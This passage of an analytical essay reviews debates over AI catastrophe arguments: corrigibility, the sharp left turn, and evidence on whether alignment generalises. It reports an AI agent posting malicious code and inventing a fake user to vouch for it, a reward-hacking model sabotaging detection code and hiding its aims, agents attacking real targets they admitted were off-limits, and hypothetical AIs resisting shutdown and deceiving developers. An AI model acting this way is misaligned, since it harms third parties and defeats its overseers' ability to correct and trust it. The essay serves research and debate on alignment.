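People can therefore check and trust some work that they could not have produced and do not yet understand, which is more than Christiano's argument needed. Lean can check a proof because mathematicians first write down exactly what it must establish, and nothing outside the proof affects whether it succeeds. No one knows how to write a comparable statement for "this plan will leave people alive and in control". Christiano's experience of ordinary research is closer to checking an AI's plan, but most researchers are not trying to deceive the people who check their work. The mathematical example does not refute item 30 for plans that depend on how the world will react.

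### Whether an AI can accept correction

An AI that is *corrigible*, meaning willing to let its operators correct it or shut it down, would make every other mistake less serious. In item 23, Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility runs against consequentialist reasoning, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of nearly any other errand. Bensinger relays another way of stating the difficulty, which is that people want a plan that can overcome almost any obstacle to its target but still gives way whenever its operators try to change the target.

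In item 24, Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches to alignment that he thinks people confuse. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that it can safely ignore anyone who tries to stop it. He thinks human values are too complicated for this to work on the first try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all our values but still doesn't take over. He compares making an AI corrigible to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Developers might get that answer in training, but a system that understands arithmetic can also work out the sum as 2 × 222 or 200 + 200 + 44, and it will keep getting 444.

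The analogy explains why a narrow rule against resisting shutdown might fail. An AI that reasons well will notice in many different ways that it can't finish its task once it is off. But whether to resist shutdown, unlike whether 444 is the right answer, depends on what the agent wants. Resisting is the right choice only for an agent that cares more about its task than about deferring to its operators. An agent with the opposite priorities could foresee the loss of its task and accept it without making a mistake. MIRI's own principle of orthogonality implies that such an agent is possible. It is hard to describe precisely and hard to train, and Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps is one attempt at the description.

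Yudkowsky cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for a corrigible agent as evidence that corrigibility is hard. Christiano considers this weak evidence because society has put very little effort into the problem, and he thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. This is a good reply to anyone who calls corrigibility impossible, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who argues that nobody will solve it in time, partly because so little effort has gone into it.

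The obvious substitutes have problems too. Developers could train an AI to stop thinking whenever it approached a dangerous topic, but Bensinger says they don't know how to specify which topics are dangerous, and in practice topics are hard to separate. They could also limit how hard the AI tries, but that may make it useless, and it might still build another AI that tries harder.

### What eight DeepMind researchers thought

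*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records what eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI company, thought of Yudkowsky's list. They largely agreed that abilities spill over into unwanted uses (item 8) and that corrigibility is unnatural for a consequentialist reasoner (item 23). They thought something had to end the period of acute danger, but they rejected the claim that it had to be a pivotal act, meaning a single act by a few people (item 6). They also rejected item 24, because they didn't see their colleagues confusing the two approaches and thought the difficulties of building corrigible AI could be overcome.

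They were divided on the other steps. Some thought cooperation between Western laboratories might gain enough time, or that narrow AI could help people cooperate. Others thought weak systems would not end the danger. One commented on item 30, repeating Christiano's point that verification is easier than generation.

The survey's organisers pointed out that people often agreed with a statement but not with what it implied about the risk, and a single rating could not separate the two. On item 23, one respondent agreed that corrigibility is unnatural for consequentialist reasoning but disagreed that everything tends towards *pure* consequentialism. Another thought developers could avoid building arbitrarily consequentialist systems. Their agreement with item 23 therefore doesn't mean they considered it fatal.

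The person who ran the survey later wrote, without repeating it, that the pattern probably still held or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement. In the same comment, they described the best language models of the time as surprisingly non-consequentialist for their ability. Those models were far weaker than 2026 models, so neither observation is much of a guide to what the team would say now.

### Useful work and danger in 2026

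The proofs of late 2026 support the first half of Christiano's prediction about timing. AI has done original work at the highest level in a difficult science without killing anyone. Anyone who thought research of this quality would require an AI already capable of killing everyone has to revise that view. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't stop another developer from building a dangerous AI, so item 7 still stands. It also doesn't show whether AI can do alignment research, where no program can confirm that an answer is right.

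AI agents are further from doing AI research by themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) supports the claim in its title with early evidence from two case studies. Many evaluations over the previous year had found agents making progress on AI research, but only on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

That is mildly reassuring about runaway self-improvement, which would need AI that can do such research without people. But it is bad news for Christiano's hope, because an AI that can't do open-ended research on making models more capable probably can't do it on alignment either. When AI does become good at research, it will matter a great deal whether it gets good at capabilities research or alignment research first. Capabilities research may well come first, because developers can measure whether a new training method makes a model more capable but have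 no equally good way to measure whether it makes a much stronger future model safe.

Useful work came before catastrophe, as Christiano expected, but not before dangerous behaviour. His own example, reported in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is a Claude agent that posted malicious code to a public software site during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented another user to vouch for the code. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that sceptics used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks both have now happened.

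Christiano has become much more worried. In *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

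Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presents this as a change of view by someone who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and be made safe. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Christiano's views remarkably close to those Christiano might have given in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky fits Mowshowitz's reading better. He already wrote there that AI had a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity, and that the world could become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of feeling AI's first large effects.

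He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. His warning therefore doesn't support the case for a pivotal act. But his estimate of how much time AI will have for useful work on alignment has changed. He thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers could make more progress in algorithms than in nearly a decade before. He thinks no current method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence, and he hopes AI will find a solution during that acceleration.

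## Whether abilities will outrun alignment in a sharp left turn

Christiano hopes that AI will solve alignment while AI research is accelerating. This requires the AI doing the research to stay aligned as it becomes more capable, and Soares predicts that by default it won't.

### How the turn would happen

Soares argues that an AI trained on many tasks keeps learning the same general skill, which also works on tasks it never trained on. Debugging software, planning delivery routes and predicting chemical reactions require different facts, but an AI always does better at them if it notices its mistakes and keeps track of causes. Soares compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for everything else. In item 22 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a fairly simple structure explains why complicated minds work, and that alignment has no equally simple core.

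Item 21 explains why training can correct an AI's false beliefs but may not correct its goals. An AI that wrongly believes a bridge will hold makes a bad prediction, which training corrects, but an AI with the wrong goal may make no mistake at all. Suppose developers reward cleaning robots whenever a camera shows a tidy room. One robot may aim for tidy rooms and another for tidy pictures, and both earn the same score until the second gets a chance to tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. Soares calls the goal a free parameter because different goals can earn the same score in training.

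The last step of the argument relies on instrumental convergence. A trained habit of accepting shutdown interferes with almost any goal, so Soares expects an AI to override it as its reasoning improves.

His example is an imaginary laboratory called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulated worlds to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. The AIs let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and the system keeps this lesson because it is part of thinking accurately. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives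 the staff when that is useful.

One reader asked Soares why an AI should learn to pursue goals this relentlessly around the time it learns to do science. Even if the two skills share a structure, learning one may not bring the other. Matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy did not enable people to create huge amounts of matter. A long gap between the two skills could let developers get a lot of scientific work out of AI before its restraints failed.

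### A jump in ability and a failure of alignment

Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean an AI crossing into the kind of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter, is only one way this could happen, and points out that humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

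He predicts that an AI's abilities will grow quickly and that alignment will fail to keep up, but either could happen without the other. Its abilities might grow slowly while its goals drifted away from what its developers wanted, or they might grow quickly while its goals stayed the same. Fast growth makes an alignment failure much more dangerous, because developers would have little time to notice and fix it.

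Items 10 to 16 of *AGI Ruin* are mainly about *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Developers can't train an AI not to kill people by letting it kill them and marking that as an error. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and rely on that training still working once it is powerful (item 10). They can't rehearse the dangerous task either (item 11). A smarter AI also has new options, so problems may appear for the first time or return after an apparent fix (item 12).

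Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear late. If deceiving the developers is about average in when it appears, around half of the problems will first appear after it (item 13). An AI's first real chance to overthrow its makers may come only when it is strong enough to succeed. He expects training against staged versions of that choice to produce patches that break (item 14). A fast gain in ability could defeat many safeguards at once (item 15). Even intense training on an exact score doesn't make an AI adopt that score as its goal (item 16).

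In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single leap from low to high intelligence, and that developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. They would die if they failed to solve it, but solving it would let them study the problems it had been hiding. He considers Yudkowsky's general reasoning about distribution shift roughly right on many points but too sloppy to support a chain of several inferences.

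Christiano is closer to MIRI on goals. He agrees that, at some level of ability, AIs with very different motivations would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. He also agrees that an AI will learn an accurate model of the world more robustly than it learns to be nice. He mainly disagrees with MIRI about whether AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly.

In a follow-up post, Soares considers the objection that each correction in training teaches the AI a little about how to succeed and a little about what its makers value, so its abilities and alignment should improve together. He answers that much of the gain in ability will come from outside training, in the way that modern people get many of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Corrections in training can't keep an AI's goals in line with abilities it picks up elsewhere. This is a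 reasonable worry about AI that learns while it works, but developers could also correct such an AI while it works, so Soares's argument holds only if the new abilities arrive faster than the corrections.

### What human evolution can tell us about AI

Both MIRI texts rely heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the people it produced wanted food and sex. For a long time those desires led to children anyway. When people came to understand reproduction, they invented contraception rather than making reproduction their goal. Yudkowsky adds that this break between what people wanted and what selection favoured came late, in a burst of new technology, and not as soon as people took up farming.

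Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans made their leap in ability for reasons that don't apply to AI. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but their knowledge dies with them and only their genes carry information forward. Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution takes one step. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate is crude, since it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, but even an error of a factor of a hundred wouldn't close the gap.

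AI developers have no similar store of wasted learning to draw on, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model. To repeat evolution's leap, Pope says, they would have to build a learner whose own training ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that created it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. He also denies that contraception shows a trained system misbehaving in new surroundings, because each person learns from birth, so ancient and modern people are more like two systems trained on different data.

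Pope's account of the past is open to doubt. Many animals already pass on some of what they learn through imitation and parental teaching. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when it performs an action and when it watches another do the same. If passing on more between generations was so valuable, it is odd that evolution didn't produce a species that did so before humans. A critic who raised this point suggested that the decisive event may have been the start of culture, which set off a second evolutionary search across many brains at once. He was wary of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction, but thought nobody understood what happened well enough to say that AI could not repeat it.

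Another critic of Pope argued that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, that history would have been reassuring about AI, so the actual history must be at least slightly worrying. This refutes Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. But it doesn't justify making the analogy between evolution and AI training as central as MIRI does, because a single case produced by a process without foresight is weak evidence about a process that people design and watch.

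Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. His conclusion is tentative, and he allows that the programme could still break down when superintelligence arrives.

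Pope doesn't rule out a fast rise in ability. AI could speed up AI research or gather its own training data, and he thinks the second is riskier because it could lead an AI away from human values. But he expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight of them and eleven advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances will catastrophically interfere with any of the methods. Anyone can test this by applying an advance and checking whether the alignment method still works. Such tests are useful, but Soares predicts failure in systems much more capable than the ones Pope had in mind.

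### Knowing what people want and acting on it

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge makes the opposite prediction to Soares. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults criticise results far more often than they achieve them. In AI training, a small component attached to a large model is often enough to score its outputs. He adds that language models learn about human values from the huge amount people have written about them. And an AI can assume that something is bad when it is unsure whether it is good, but has no similarly simple rule for when it is unsure how to do something.

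These are good reasons to expect a capable AI to *know* what people want. Soares had already accepted that AI would answer moral questions well, and said it would be a mistake to find this reassuring. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that the main obstacle isn't an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want it to want. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and that an AI might find outputs that its scoring component wrongly rates highly.

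Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), shares Pope's doubts about evolution as a model of AI training but is more pessimistic. He says scientific progress requires people to generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and keep building on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. An AI that could do all this in any field would keep discovering new options, changing the situations in which its motives had to work.

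Byrnes illustrates this with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago to leave many descendants. Ev gives them a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, tests them in Africa, and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Their brains are basically the same, but their discoveries have changed what those drives lead them to do. A reader replied that AI developers give their systems a far more detailed specification than Ev did, including law, philosophy and millions of personal stories. Byrnes accepts that developers can do better than Ev and supervise more closely, but he expects close supervision to end once AI works autonomously.

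Some of what Byrnes wrote about the limits of AI is out of date. He noted that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, but that changed with the proofs of 2026. He also said that public models could not yet generate, select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. The 2026 results make that claim harder to defend for mathematics, although, as he pointed out, a proof checker can do the selecting there. The results are weaker evidence about fields such as military strategy or business, which have no comparable checker.

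The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, argues that an AI may not need human-like motives to be safe. He accepts that AI may have strange drives, and that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost no value. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which depends more on how it judges actions than on what future it wants. A person can refuse to lie without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. An AI could refuse to seize power in the same way, even if its reasons were odd, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it doesn't recognise cats the way people do.

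Carlsmith also notes that humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have made them aim for it. AI, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, which makes these concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape its motives.

But people will also want AI to pursue some long-term results tenaciously. An AI told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful plans that are technically legal. If an AI has thousands of easy ways to take over, refusing to lie or steal will rule out only some of them. Carlsmith therefore relies partly on limiting what an AI can do, and is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on the restraint of alien minds smarter than people.

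### Experiments on how alignment carries over

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested what happens when a model learns *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also became willing to cooperate with malicious people and to hide its aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented the wider misbehaviour.

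Good behaviour can spread too. In another set of experiments, developers used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits, which improved results on more than 80% of the tests outside the training, compared with a baseline that used the same computing power. When they rewarded good behaviour only in the field of health, the model also cheated and deceived less in other fields. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a different method, training a model on documents about aligned AI. This changed the model's behaviour in tests close to those documents, but in realistic chat and agent tests it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about misaligned AI. So alignment carries over with some methods and not with others, which doesn't fit a general law that it spreads easily or that it fails to spread.

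The most detailed evidence comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an AI agent submitted malicious code to a public project. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 10 runs out of 122 in which agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

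Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the episode in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. For each version, they let the model continue its task and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, the model usually said when asked that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

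Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the target was simulated, such as the presence of a file that any programmer using an AI assistant might have. Every reason the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the attack continue.

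This result fits the idea that moral knowledge is easier to teach than moral conduct, and it is a reason not to take comfort from Millidge's argument. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. But the experiment doesn't show a sharp left turn, because the model was pursuing the task people had given it, and nobody observed a jump in ability that broke previously working alignment. The incident fits Carlsmith's description of earlier ones, in which AIs mostly misbehaved for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task.

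Newer Anthropic models attacked less, and the newest in the comparison, Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. Better alignment may explain part of this, but Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and models with that awareness generally don't attack. The researchers left out another recent model, GPT-6 Astra, because it recognised the simulation too often. As models get better at spotting tests, good results in simulations become less informative about how they behave in real use.

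### Whether evidence could refute the prediction

Soares anticipated the charge that nobody can test his claim. He said that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind, and that he expected AI to improve on some measures of alignment before the turn without solving the underlying problem. He could change his mind if scientists came to understand intelligence well enough to undermine his model, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify the thresholds, but hoped he would recognise them. He admitted that sceptics might therefore stay sceptical until it was too late, and called this inconvenient.

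Soares said in advance which evidence he would consider weak, which is better than explaining it away afterwards. But he left the thresholds vague, so it is hard to tell whether his prediction is holding up. AI that proves famous conjectures might seem to have passed a threshold, yet Soares can answer that it has not mastered physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. Byrnes also says that today's models can't settle the dispute, because he expects the turn to come later.

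Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. By the same standard, if the improvement in newer models is weak evidence about what happens after a sharp left turn, so is the misconduct of Mythos 5.

Soares's argument implies that stronger general reasoning should tend to weaken trained restraints unless developers find a way to prevent it. Researchers can test this before a sharp left turn happens. Repeating the AISI comparison across several generations of models would show whether the gap between the models' statements and their actions grows with ability. The researchers would need tests that the models could not distinguish from real work.
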